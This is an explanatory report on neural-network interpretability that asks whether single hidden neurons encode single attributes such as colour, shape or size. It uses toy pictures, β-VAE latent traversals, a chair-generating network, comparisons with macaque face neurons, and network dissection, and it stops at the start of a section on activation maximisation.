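# Testing whether single neurons in small neural networks encode colour, shape or size

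## What a hidden neuron is and what a disentangled encoding means

A neural network computes an output from an input in a series of layers, each made up of simple elements called neurons. The first layer holds the input, such as the pixels of a picture, and the last holds the output, such as the name of the object in the picture. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and their neurons are called hidden neurons. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are close to the correct ones, but nobody specifies what the hidden neurons should compute.

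Suppose a network has learned to report the colour, shape and size of simple objects. Its hidden layers must carry information about all three. One neuron may depend on colour alone and another on shape alone, or every neuron may depend partly on all three properties, so that the colour can be determined only from the whole layer. Neuroscientists ask a similar question about brains. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes a tradition in which single neurons are tuned to specific features, such as the orientation-tuned cells of the primary visual cortex that Hubel and Wiesel described in 1968. On a rival view, only the joint activity of the whole population carries meaning.

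### Eight pictures and a small network

Each example picture is a grid of five by five pixels with one object in the middle. The object is red or blue, a square or a cross, and large or small, which makes eight pictures. An attribute is a property that varies across the inputs. Here the attributes are colour, shape and size, each with two values. The large square fills the grid, and the small square fills the three-by-three block at its centre. The large cross is the middle row and the middle column (nine pixels), and the small cross is the centre pixel and its four direct neighbours. The network receives two numbers for each pixel, one for red and one for blue, each 0 or 1, so a picture is a list of 50 numbers.

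A hidden neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and usually adds a constant, the bias. It then passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron's activation is the single number it outputs for a given input. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give the example of a neuron with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a weighted sum of about −3.02, which ReLU changes to 0. In a feed-forward network, the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and none feed back to earlier layers.

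Four neurons with hand-picked weights illustrate how a neuron can respond to the eight pictures. The first has a weight of 1 on the red value of the centre pixel and 0 everywhere else. Every object covers the centre, so this neuron outputs 1 for all red pictures and 0 for all blue ones. The second adds the red and blue values of a pixel diagonally next to the centre, which both squares cover and neither cross does. The third adds the same two values for the middle pixel of the top row, which only large objects reach. The fourth adds all 25 red values.

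| Picture | Centre pixel, red | Diagonal pixel | Top-row pixel | Sum of all red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Small red square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Large red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Small red cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Large blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large blue cross | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Small blue cross | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

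The first three are single-attribute neurons, meaning that the activation of each changes with one attribute but not with the other two. The fourth is a mixed neuron, meaning that its activation depends on two or more attributes. Its activation for red pictures ranges from 5 to 25 depending on shape and size, so the label "red" does not fully describe it, even though it is active for every red picture and inactive for every blue one.

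The description so far applies to a recognition network, which takes in an image and outputs attributes. A generating network does the reverse, taking in three attribute codes and outputting 50 pixel values. It also has hidden neurons, with the same kind of weights, biases and activation functions. Engineers often join the two, so that a recognition network compresses a picture into a few numbers and a generating network rebuilds the picture from them. These numbers form a hidden layer of the combined system. If training does nothing to separate the attributes in that layer, changing a single neuron causes changes all over the rebuilt image, according to *Learning Disentangled Representations via Independent Subspaces* (2019). A figure in Europhysics News illustrates the case where the attributes are separated, using objects much like the eight above, also on 25 pixels. When each of three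 hidden features follows colour, size or shape, it is easy to produce a new picture with a chosen colour.

Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that each neuron applies the same small set of weights at every place in the image and outputs a map with one number for each place. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a "channel" and use "neuron" for one position in it. The wider usage, in which the neuron is whatever produces the map, suits questions about attributes better because a detector for red applies the same weights everywhere in the image.

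### The same information in two layers

This example leaves out size. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a cross. One network has a hidden layer of two neurons with activations (c, s). Another has a hidden layer with activations ((c + s)/√2, (c − s)/√2).

| Picture | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Red cross | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
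| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Blue cross | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

Plotted with one neuron on each axis, each layer's activations form the four corners of a square with sides of length 2. The second layer's square is rotated by 45 degrees. The rotation loses no information, because we can recover c and s from the second layer's activations, h₁ and h₂, as c = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and s = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. An attribute is linearly decodable from a layer if a weighted sum of the layer's activations recovers it. Both attributes are linearly decodable from both layers.

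In the first layer, one neuron can be labelled "colour" and the other "shape". In the second layer, the first neuron is positive for red squares, negative for blue crosses and zero for everything else, so neither label fits it. Someone who saw only the first layer's colour neuron could always name the colour correctly, while someone who saw only this second-layer neuron would be certain of the colour for two of the four pictures and have to guess for the other two, averaging 75 per cent correct.

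A third layer, for comparison, has the activations (c, c·s). It also holds all the information, since multiplying the two activations gives s. But changing a square to a cross lowers the second neuron's activation for red objects and raises it for blue ones. Shape therefore has no direction of its own, and no weighted sum of the two activations recovers it better than chance.

An encoding is disentangled if different attributes vary along separate directions of the layer's activations. The layers (c, s) and ((c + s)/√2, (c − s)/√2) are both disentangled, but (c, c·s) is not. An encoding is axis-aligned if it is disentangled and each neuron depends on at most one attribute, which is true only of (c, s) among these three layers.

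Whether the difference matters to the network depends on what happens to the layer's output. If the next layer takes plain weighted sums, its weights can undo the rotation, and the two networks behave identically on every picture. But ReLU works on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the encoding. Applied to (c, s), it leaves four distinct pairs of numbers. Applied to the rotated layer, it turns both blue pictures into (0, 0), which makes a blue square and a blue cross indistinguishable to later layers. (A bias of √2 on each neuron before the ReLU would prevent the loss.) Sparse wiring matters as well. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on the concept of representation in several sciences, counts linearly decodable information as stored in a usable format. It adds that real neural connections are typically sparse, so a rotated encoding may not always be equivalent to the original.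 A later neuron connected to only one neuron of the rotated layer would be limited to the 75 per cent.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* points out that if a layer's axes were arbitrary, analysing single neurons would recover nothing that a random direction would not. In language models, it finds the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they match to some degree across different models. For networks that process images and sound, it cites a seemingly stronger result by Khosla and colleagues, who found that the original axes were reliably better aligned across systems than randomly rotated ones. Neither finding implies that a given neuron has a one-word label. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) treats neurons as the coordinate directions of a layer and observes that such directions need not have a stable meaning. A layer may also store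 more features than it has neurons (superposition).

### One word for both ideas

Authors use "disentangled" for both the wider idea and the narrower one, often without saying which they mean. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, define it as single neurons responding to single attributes. They write a layer as z = Me + b, where e lists the attributes and M is a table of weights with one row per neuron, and require every row of M to have at most one non-zero entry. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) has the same ideal, with one neuron for "colour and colour only" and another for shape. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) includes axis alignment in its formal definition.

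Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, define disentanglement by the readout instead. They look for a table of weights A that recovers the attributes from the layer, and they call the encoding disentangled if the rows of A are approximately perpendicular. A row can draw on several neurons, and the networks they trained had mixed neurons. The rotated layer above meets this criterion because its readout weights, (1, 1)/√2 for colour and (1, −1)/√2 for shape, are exactly perpendicular. The same layer is entangled by the rule of Whittington and colleagues, because each of its neurons has two non-zero weights.

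Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, tried to settle what "disentangled" means by considering changes in the world. Their example is an object that moves on a grid and changes colour. An encoding is disentangled if it splits into separate subspaces, so that a change of colour affects only the colour subspace, a horizontal move affects only the subspace for horizontal position, and so on. The subspaces need not line up with the neurons, and they state that any rotation of the axes is acceptable. They also report that the field disagreed on this point, and the disagreement has continued. *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations* (2020) describes disentangled encodings as ones where single neurons stand for single attributes, but trains its own networks towards encodings that are linear and not necessarily axis-aligned.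 It also cites doubts that the stricter property helps with later tasks. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, still find no unified theory.

A smaller dispute concerns how many neurons may encode one attribute. Some authors require exactly one. Whittington and colleagues allow several, provided none of them also depends on something else, and the definition of axis-aligned given above follows theirs. A practical argument for allowing several is that some attributes, such as an object's orientation, are circular, and a single number cannot represent a full turn without a jump somewhere. In one of their worked examples, Higgins and colleagues represent each circular attribute as a point on a circle, which takes two numbers.

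### Picture sets with known attributes

Eight pictures are enough to define the terms, but experiments need more. Researchers mostly use two larger sets that follow the same plan. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) made *dSprites*, a set of flat white shapes on a black background, as what they call a unit test of disentanglement. Burgess and Kim (2018) made *3D Shapes Dataset*, a set of coloured scenes in which a solid object stands on a floor in front of a wall. Pictures in both sets measure 64 by 64 pixels.

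| dSprites: attribute | Values | 3D Shapes: attribute | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 (white) | Floor hue | 10 |
| Shape | 3 (square, ellipse, heart) | Wall hue | 10 |
| Scale | 6 | Object hue | 10 |
| Orientation | 40 | Scale | 8 |
| Horizontal position | 32 | Shape | 4 |
| Vertical position | 32 | Orientation | 15 |
| **Pictures** | **737,280** | **Pictures** | **480,000** |

Plain dSprites lists colour among its six attributes but gives it only one value, so no experiment on it can find a colour neuron. Each 3D Shapes picture has separate colours for the floor, the wall and the object, so saying that a neuron "responds to red" is incomplete until someone checks which of the three is red.

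Each set contains every combination of attribute values exactly once, and each picture is labelled with its values. For any picture in 3D Shapes, nine others differ from it only in object hue, so an experimenter can change the hue alone and see whether a neuron's activation changes. Hue and shape are also independent across the set. In photographs, attributes may be correlated. Ripe strawberries, for example, are red, small and roughly conical, so a neuron that responds to them could be responding to any of these attributes.

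The list of attributes is still a human choice. In a dSprites network, a neuron whose activation follows the sum of horizontal and vertical position counts as mixed because the table lists the two positions separately. If the table had a single entry for "position", the same neuron would count as a single-attribute neuron. Higgins and colleagues point out that an encoding is disentangled only relative to a particular way of dividing up the changes. The attributes listed for dSprites and 3D Shapes at least cover everything that varies, as Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) note in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* when explaining why they chose these sets. They add that in most practical settings nobody knows the process that produced the data, and human annotators can label only the attributes they perceive.

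## Switching on one neuron and looking at the image it produces

A generating network turns numbers into a picture, so a researcher can learn what one of its hidden neurons does by changing the neuron's activation and looking at the result. The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a hidden layer and set every neuron in it to zero.
2. Run the remaining layers and keep the picture as a baseline.
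3. Set one neuron to a positive value and leave the others at zero.
4. Run the remaining layers again and compare the two pictures.

In a second procedure, the researcher feeds in a real object's description, records the layer's activations, raises one of them and runs the remaining layers again. Any change in the picture comes from that neuron, because the layer's other activations stay the same.

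The two procedures can disagree about the same neuron. Suppose that a network for drawing the five-by-five pictures has a hidden layer of 27 neurons. Neuron r is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, and neuron b is the reverse. Each of the other 25 neurons belongs to one pixel and is 1 if the object covers that pixel. If m is the activation of a pixel's own neuron, the pixel's two colour values are

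red = max(0, r + m − 1)  and  blue = max(0, b + m − 1)

This network draws all eight pictures correctly, and r depends on colour alone. But with every other neuron at zero, setting r to 1 gives max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 at every pixel, so the picture stays black and r seems to do nothing. Setting r to 2 gives a red value of 1 at every pixel, which produces the large red square, so an observer might conclude that r encodes a shape and a size as well as a colour. If we start from the small blue cross and raise r from 0 to 1, the five pixels of the cross turn from blue to violet and nothing else changes, so we correctly identify r as a colour neuron.

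### A network that draws chairs

Dosovitskiy, Springenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks*, applied both procedures to a network that draws chairs from a three-part description. The class specifies which of 809 chair models to draw, as a list of zeros with a single 1. The viewpoint gives the camera's horizontal angle and elevation. The transformation part gives the settings for changes the researchers made to the training pictures: shifting, zooming, stretching, rotating in the picture plane, and altering the hue, saturation and brightness. The training set showed each chair from 62 viewpoints, and the network learned to reproduce the correct 128-by-128-pixel picture from each description.

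Each part of the description first passes through its own stream of two layers, FC1 and FC2, with 512 neurons per layer. (FC stands for "fully connected": every neuron receives the activations of all neurons in the layer before.) The three streams are then joined and pass through two more layers, FC3 and FC4, with 1,024 neurons each. FC5 and a series of "up-convolutional" layers expand the result into a picture.

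With one randomly chosen neuron active and the rest of its layer at zero, the pictures depended strongly on the layer.

| Layer | Information in the layer | Pictures from single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| FC1 and FC2, class stream | Chair model only | Clearly chairs, but much alike |
| FC3 and FC4 | Model, viewpoint and transformation | Still chair-like, much less realistic |
| FC5 and first up-convolutional layer | Coarse picture | Blurry clouds |
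| Last two up-convolutional layers before the output | Fine picture | Edge-like patterns |

For FC1 and FC2, Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the viewpoint and transformation inputs fixed. The resulting pictures differed most visibly in whether the chairs had armrests. The researchers say that activating single neurons gives only a rough idea of what each layer encodes. It cannot show how the network functions, because that involves many neurons in combination.

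*Supplementary Material for "Learning to Generate Chairs with Convolutional Neural Networks"* follows this up by testing whether the FC1 pictures looked alike because the activations were too weak or because only one neuron was switched on, and finds that both mattered. The original pictures used an activation of 10. When the researchers varied it from 2 to 25, larger values produced larger changes, but the most extreme values produced pictures that no longer resembled chairs. When they varied two neurons together, each from 0 to 9, the pictures combined the effects of the two. They also switched on random groups of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 neurons. Larger groups gave more varied chairs, while small groups gave squarer, more armchair-like ones. The researchers chose the activation for each group size by hand to get the most attractive pictures, so the group sizes can only be compared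 loosely.

### Neurons for zoom, rotation and colour

One of the FC4 pictures seemed to show an enlarged chair. Dosovitskiy and colleagues looked more closely and found that the neuron behind it controlled zoom, and that FC4 had similar neurons for the other transformations. They demonstrated these with the second procedure, starting from the activations of a real chair and raising one neuron at a time. One neuron moved the chair upwards and another enlarged it. Two stretched it, one horizontally and one vertically, and two rotated it, one in each direction. Of the three that affected colour, one increased the saturation, one decreased it and one turned the chair violet.

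Separate neurons control opposite changes, such as the two rotations, probably because ReLU rules out negative activations. The weights from these neurons to FC5 are consistent with their effects. The colour neurons' weights are roughly constant across the picture, while the spatial neurons' weights often differ between its two halves. The supplement reports a separate neuron for "more or less every" transformation, which is a little more cautious than the main paper. None of the nine examples controls brightness, although the training transformations included it.

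The researchers gave the network zoom, rotation and colour as separate settings, apart from the chair model and the viewpoint. The FC4 neurons that look like single-attribute neurons therefore show that the network preserved a separation it was given, which is a weaker result than finding one in pictures. FC3 and FC4 could still have mixed everything, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues were surprised that the transformation information passed through all the fully connected layers unchanged. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) describes a network that received separate horizontal and vertical coordinates but failed to draw combinations of them that were missing from the training set. According to the paper, the deeper layers appear either to mix the coordinates again or to rely on memorised local features.

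The chair network had no separate inputs for armrests, backs or legs, since its class input only numbers the chair models. The paper reports no neurons specialised for these attributes. The researchers could still change them by adding and subtracting the FC2 activations of whole chairs, which turned an armchair into a similar chair without arms, and a stick back into a solid one. The same arithmetic worked just as well on the class inputs, where it amounts to blending several numbered chairs, so these results are not evidence that FC2 in particular has a direction for armrests spread over many neurons.

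Changing a neuron's activation shows how the neuron affects the image, not which inputs activate it. Raising the zoom neuron's activation enlarges the chair, but that activation may not depend only on the zoom setting. It might also be higher for some chair models than for others. Testing this would require varying the inputs and recording the activation.

### What setting the other neurons to zero can distort

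During training, the layers after the tested one received only the activations that real descriptions produce, in which many neurons are active together. Training therefore did not determine what they should produce from a single activation of 10 among 511 zeros. The zeros also do not represent the absence of an object. The later layers still have their biases, and in the FC1 and FC2 experiment the viewpoint and transformation streams were still running, so some of the chair-like appearance of those pictures may come from the rest of the network and not from the active neuron.

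Dosovitskiy and colleagues also took the FC1 activations of real chairs and set increasing shares of the non-zero ones to zero, starting with the weakest. Removing up to half of them made practically no difference, removing three-quarters deformed the chairs slightly, and removing nine-tenths left them very distorted. Switching on a single neuron is much further from normal operation than keeping the strongest tenth of the active neurons. The researchers concluded that FC1 has a distributed encoding that is reasonably robust to small losses.

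Neurons also affect one another. FC5 is a map of eight by eight positions, and in another experiment the researchers kept only the activations in a central block, which they enlarged in steps from two by two to the full map. The chair was sharp in the middle, where many neighbouring neurons were active, and blurry towards the edge of the block. Its legs ended abruptly with the second-largest block and appeared in full only with the whole map. Dosovitskiy and colleagues take this as a sign of strong suppression between neighbouring neurons. If they are right, zeroing the rest of a layer hides part of what a neuron does, because a neuron that mainly suppresses others will seem to do nothing when the others are already inactive. The blurry clouds from single FC5 neurons are also misleading, since the same neurons produce sharp chairs when they are active together.

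Starting from a real object avoids most of these problems. The result then holds only for that object and for moderate changes, so the researcher has to repeat the test with other objects. The reverse test, removing a neuron from a working image generator, instead shows whether the network depends on that neuron.

### The β-VAE and varying one latent neuron

The chair network was given its attributes. A harder test is whether a network can learn to use one neuron per attribute from unlabelled pictures. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed a network to do this in *β-VAE*. It is a modified variational autoencoder (VAE), a version of the joined recognition and generating networks described earlier. The neurons in the layer between the two networks are called latent neurons.

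For each picture, the recognition network gives every latent neuron a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The neuron's activation is a random number drawn from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Training maximises

(how well the picture can be rebuilt) − β × (information cost)

In symbols, this is E[log p(x|z)] − β·D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), where x is the picture and z the list of latent activations. The first term is high when the generating network gives the original picture a high probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distributions of the latent neurons are from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single latent neuron it equals

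½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A neuron with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture incurs no penalty, but it carries no information because its activation is pure noise. A neuron with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 for some picture incurs a penalty of about 2.3 when β = 1, which gives the ordinary VAE, and about 9.3 when β = 4. The larger penalty pushes the network to encode only what improves the rebuilt picture considerably.

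It is less obvious why this should lead to one attribute per neuron, because the standard normal distribution is the same in every direction and so does not by itself favour (c, s) over the rotated layer of the previous section. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) hypothesises that the network aligns its latent neurons with components that contribute differently to the quality of the rebuilt picture. For instance, horizontal and vertical position might end up in separate neurons from size because a small error in position affects that quality by a different amount than a small error in size. The hypothesis describes a tendency, and theorems discussed later in the report prove that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

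To see what a latent neuron encodes, Higgins and colleagues fed in a picture and varied that neuron from −3 to 3, three standard deviations either side of the mean, while keeping the other latent neurons at the values inferred for the picture. The generating network drew a new picture at each step. Researchers call such a series a latent traversal. This is the same as the second procedure, except that the range follows from the training objective instead of the activation being picked by hand.

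On dSprites, a β-VAE with ten latent neurons and β = 4 used one neuron for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for scale and two for rotation. The paper identifies no neuron for shape. The two rotation neurons seemed to encode the sine and cosine of the angle, but their activation repeated whenever the object looked the same again, which was once per full turn for the heart, every half turn for the ellipse and every quarter turn for the square. "Rotation" is a fair label, but the activation at a given angle also depends on shape, so these are mixed neurons by a strict reading of the definition. A traversal that starts from a single heart would not reveal this.

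In an ordinary VAE trained on the same pictures, every latent neuron but one encoded at least two attributes. To measure the difference, Higgins and colleagues drew pairs of pictures that shared the value of one attribute and differed at random in the others. They averaged the differences in latent activations over many pairs and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared attribute. It was correct 99.23 per cent of the time for the β-VAE and 61.58 per cent for the ordinary VAE, compared with 45.75 per cent for raw pixels and 44.14 per cent for an untrained VAE. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* compared the two types of network on position alone. The ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latent neurons, and a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

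The β-VAE also separated some chair attributes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had no inputs for. It was trained without labels on pictures from the same collection of chairs, with β = 5, and had different latent neurons for horizontal angle, chair width and leg style. The ordinary VAE combined width with leg style. One traversal produced an armchair on the round base of an office chair, a combination that does not occur in the training set.

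If β is too low, the network has enough capacity to encode the attributes without separating them. A β that is too high means the latent layer cannot hold all the information the attributes require, so the network has to compress several of them together. High values also blur the pictures and can eliminate attributes that change only a few pixels. If no neuron encodes a small detail, the cause may therefore be the training objective more than any difficulty in separating that detail from the rest.

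For some data, no setting seems to separate the attributes. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) trained 130 β-VAEs on pictures that varied in rotation and lighting, using several values of β and ten random starts for each. It selected the best networks with the Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), a score that is high when networks trained from different random starts learn matching latent neurons. In the selected networks, changing any one latent neuron still changed both rotation and lighting in the image. The paper also measured the latent neurons' responses to sets of 100 pictures in which either lighting or rotation was fixed and the other varied randomly. A neuron for the fixed attribute should vary less than usual across such a set, but none varied noticeably less.

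Varying one latent neuron in a traversal can produce combinations of activations that hardly occurred in training, and *dpVAEs* (2019) gives this as a reason for poor intermediate pictures. Traversals can also miss attributes. In *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021), the traversals for a network trained on a single task on 3D Shapes showed only the wall colour changing. With training on several tasks, the object's attributes also changed, independently of each other, though not perfectly.

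### Comparing latent neurons with neurons in the macaque brain

If a β-VAE tends to encode one attribute per neuron, its latent neurons might resemble those of a visual system that does the same. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with existing recordings of 159 neurons from two macaques. The neurons were in a face-selective area near the end of the visual pathway, and were recorded while the animals viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. The researchers trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, using 40 values of β between 0.5 and 20 and ten random starts for each. They kept 51 networks with high UDR scores, selecting them without using the brain recordings.

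They then predicted the firing rate of each brain neuron from a weighted sum of latent activations and asked how concentrated the weights were. If p₁, …, p_D are the shares of the total weight that fall on the D latent neurons, the score for one brain neuron is

1 + Σ pᵢ log_D pᵢ

Each brain neuron's score is 1 if a single latent neuron has all the weight and 0 if all latent neurons have equal weight. With ten latent neurons and the weight divided equally between two of them, the score is about 0.70. The overall "alignment" score averages these scores, giving more influence to brain neurons with larger total weights.

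The β-VAEs scored higher than every alternative, including ordinary VAEs, networks trained to recognise faces and a hand-built face model that neuroscientists regard as the standard. Random subsets of the brain neurons, scored against the full set of 159, did no better than the β-VAEs (p = 0.43). The scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the recorded neurons with random weighted sums of them. This result is the most relevant to single neurons, because such mixing changes the axes but keeps much of the information. Across all 400 networks, alignment rose with the UDR score (correlation 0.96).

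The match was close enough that the researchers could generate pictures of faces from brain activity. They paired each latent neuron with one brain neuron, used the brain neurons to predict the latent activations for 62 faces the network had never seen, and ran the generating network on the predictions. The best-disentangled β-VAE needed 12 brain neurons, compared with 27 for the ordinary VAE and 30 for a plain autoencoder. In a summary for DeepMind's website, Higgins and colleagues describe the faces as visually better than those of the alternative generative models. But the paper reports that rankings of the pictures by 300 people showed no significant difference between the β-VAE and the ordinary VAE.

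The labels are also less precise than examples such as "smiling" or "age" suggest. Another 300 people watched traversals of 11 latent neurons and chose a label for each from 17 options. On average, 32.1 per cent chose the most popular label, compared with 11.8 per cent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9 to 70.5 per cent, and votes were often divided between related labels such as gender and hair length. Such attributes tend to occur together in photographs of real people, so a traversal may change both even if the network has encoded only one pattern.

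A high alignment score also does not mean that one latent neuron explains most of what a brain neuron does. The score ignores brain neurons that the network cannot predict at all. In only about 10 per cent of the 159 brain neurons, a single latent neuron explained more than half as much of the variation as all 50 components of the hand-built model together. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their few latent neurons do not describe faces completely, and attribute this partly to the small training set. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) extended the approach to people. Human raters could interpret most of the model's latent neurons, and these predicted brain-scan responses well. But brain scans pool the activity of very many cells, so they cannot show whether any one cell encodes a single attribute.

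## Finding the inputs that a neuron responds to most

To understand a hidden neuron in a recognition network, a researcher can look for the pictures that make it active. Four common methods are displaying the neuron's weights as an image, collecting real images that activate it strongly, mapping where it is active, and computing an ideal input from scratch.

### Displaying the weights as an image

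A neuron in the first hidden layer has one weight for each number in the input, so we can display its weights as an image. In the five-by-five example, the neuron that adds up all the red values has a uniformly red weight image. The colour neuron's weight image is a single red pixel in the centre.

If all inputs have the same length ρ (the square root of the sum of their squared values), the weight image is also the neuron's best input, up to a scaling factor. The weighted sum is

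w·x = ‖w‖ ρ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. Only θ depends on which input we choose, and the sum is largest when θ = 0, which means x = ρw/‖w‖. The bias adds the same constant for every input, and ReLU never reverses the order of two sums, so neither changes the result as long as the best input activates the neuron at all. If each pixel may instead take any value from 0 to 1, the best input has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. It then reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

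A weight image alone does not show which attribute a neuron encodes. The neuron whose weight image is a red dot encodes colour only because every object in the eight pictures covers the centre. The shape neuron adds the red and blue values of a diagonal pixel, so its weight image is a violet dot. The dot does not suggest a square, and none of the eight pictures contains violet.

In deeper layers, the weights multiply the activations of other neurons instead of pixels, and the input that activates a neuron most need not be proportional to any fixed set of weights. Suppose p and q are the brightnesses of two neighbouring pixels, and two first-layer neurons compute max(0, p − q) and max(0, q − p). A second-layer neuron that adds them outputs |p − q|, so it responds equally to edges in opposite directions, such as (p, q) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we multiply out the weights and ignore the ReLUs,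 p and q each get a total weight of 1 − 1 = 0, even though the neuron depends on both pixels.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Some of its neurons detect boundaries between fine and coarse patterns in both directions, and their multiplied-out weights do not show the influence of certain neurons two layers back. The method works for other neurons. For example, the multiplied-out weights of a neuron that detects a black-and-white centre show that it depends on an absence of colour in the middle of its patch. Voss and colleagues usually display only the largest weights and do not know how much the many small ones matter.

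### Collecting the images that activate a neuron most

For a neuron at any depth, researchers can run a large set of images through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation and look at the top few. For the colour neuron in the example, the four red pictures tie for first place. They include both shapes and both sizes, so "red" is the obvious label. For the neuron that sums all the red values, the large red square comes first with an activation of 25, and a researcher who looked only at that picture could not tell whether its colour, shape or size mattered.

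Image sets that contain every combination of attribute values make it easier to tell which attribute a neuron responds to. In 3D Shapes, a neuron that depends only on object hue and is most active for one hue would respond equally strongly to all 48,000 pictures with that hue, which include every combination of the other attributes. Photographs are less helpful. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a neuron activated by a picture of a lawn mower on grass, where it is unclear whether the grass matters. They add that the search requires images similar to the training data, and that even a large collection may lack informative ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also mentions the amount of computation needed to run every neuron on so many images.

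### Maps of where a neuron is active

If a network takes only two numbers as input, we can map how a neuron responds to every possible input. In *GINN*, Darlow (2018) trained a network to take a pixel's position (x, y) in a black-and-white picture and predict the pixel's colour. The network has three hidden layers of sixteen neurons each. For each neuron, Darlow draws the boundary between the positions where its ReLU output is zero and those where it is positive.

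A first-layer neuron's boundary is the straight line w₁x + w₂y + b = 0. Changing the bias shifts the line, and changing the weights alters its slope. A second-layer neuron adds up the activations of first-layer neurons, each of which is zero on one side of its line and increases steadily on the other. Its boundary is therefore made of straight pieces and can bend only where it meets a first-layer line. Third-layer boundaries can bend where they meet the boundaries of either earlier layer.

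If we treat horizontal and vertical position as two attributes, we can identify single-attribute neurons in the first layer from the map. A vertical line means that w₂ = 0 and the neuron depends on horizontal position alone, while a slanted line means that it is mixed. In deeper layers, a vertical boundary is not enough to establish that a neuron depends on horizontal position alone, because the map shows where the activation starts but not how it varies beyond that point. Darlow also found two third-layer neurons with nearly identical boundaries, so two neurons may need the same label. In the better of the two networks he compares, the boundaries have some of the picture's left-right symmetry. A neuron with a symmetric boundary may depend on distance from the middle, which is not one of our two attributes.

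Such a plot is impossible for an input of 50 numbers, let alone a photograph. But researchers can lay a convolutional neuron's map over the image and compare it with what people see there. Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, present a method for this called network dissection. It uses images in which people have labelled objects, parts, textures and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For neuron k and concept c, the overlap score is

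IoU = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

L_c(x) is the set of pixels in image x that carry the label c. Mₖ(x) is the set of pixels where the neuron's activation map, enlarged to the size of the image, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the map exceeds it at only 0.5 per cent of all pixels in the collection. The score, called intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Both numbers are totals over the images that have labels of the same category as c, such as textures.

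Zhou and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient when the neuron highlights 100 pixels and the concept also covers 100, because an overlap of 8 pixels is enough (8/192 is about 0.042). But it can be too strict for widespread concepts. The highlighted pixels make up only 0.5 per cent of the collection, so a concept that covers more than roughly an eighth of it would fail even if every highlighted pixel lay inside it.

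They applied the method to the last convolutional layer of two classifiers, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet. They trained one version of each on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and another on Places, a collection of scenes.

| Network and training set | Neurons that detect objects | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
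| ResNet, Places | 774 | 84 |

A neuron that qualifies for several concept labels receives only the one with the highest score, so we cannot tell from these counts how many neurons encode a single attribute. A neuron with an object label may also respond to colour. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places, a neuron that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and one that had detected green came to detect baseball fields. They note that some of the neurons whose labels changed still responded to similar colours or textures. Feucht and Bau describe a later version of the method that uses the top 1 per cent of activations and a separate network to label the images.

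### Activation maximisation

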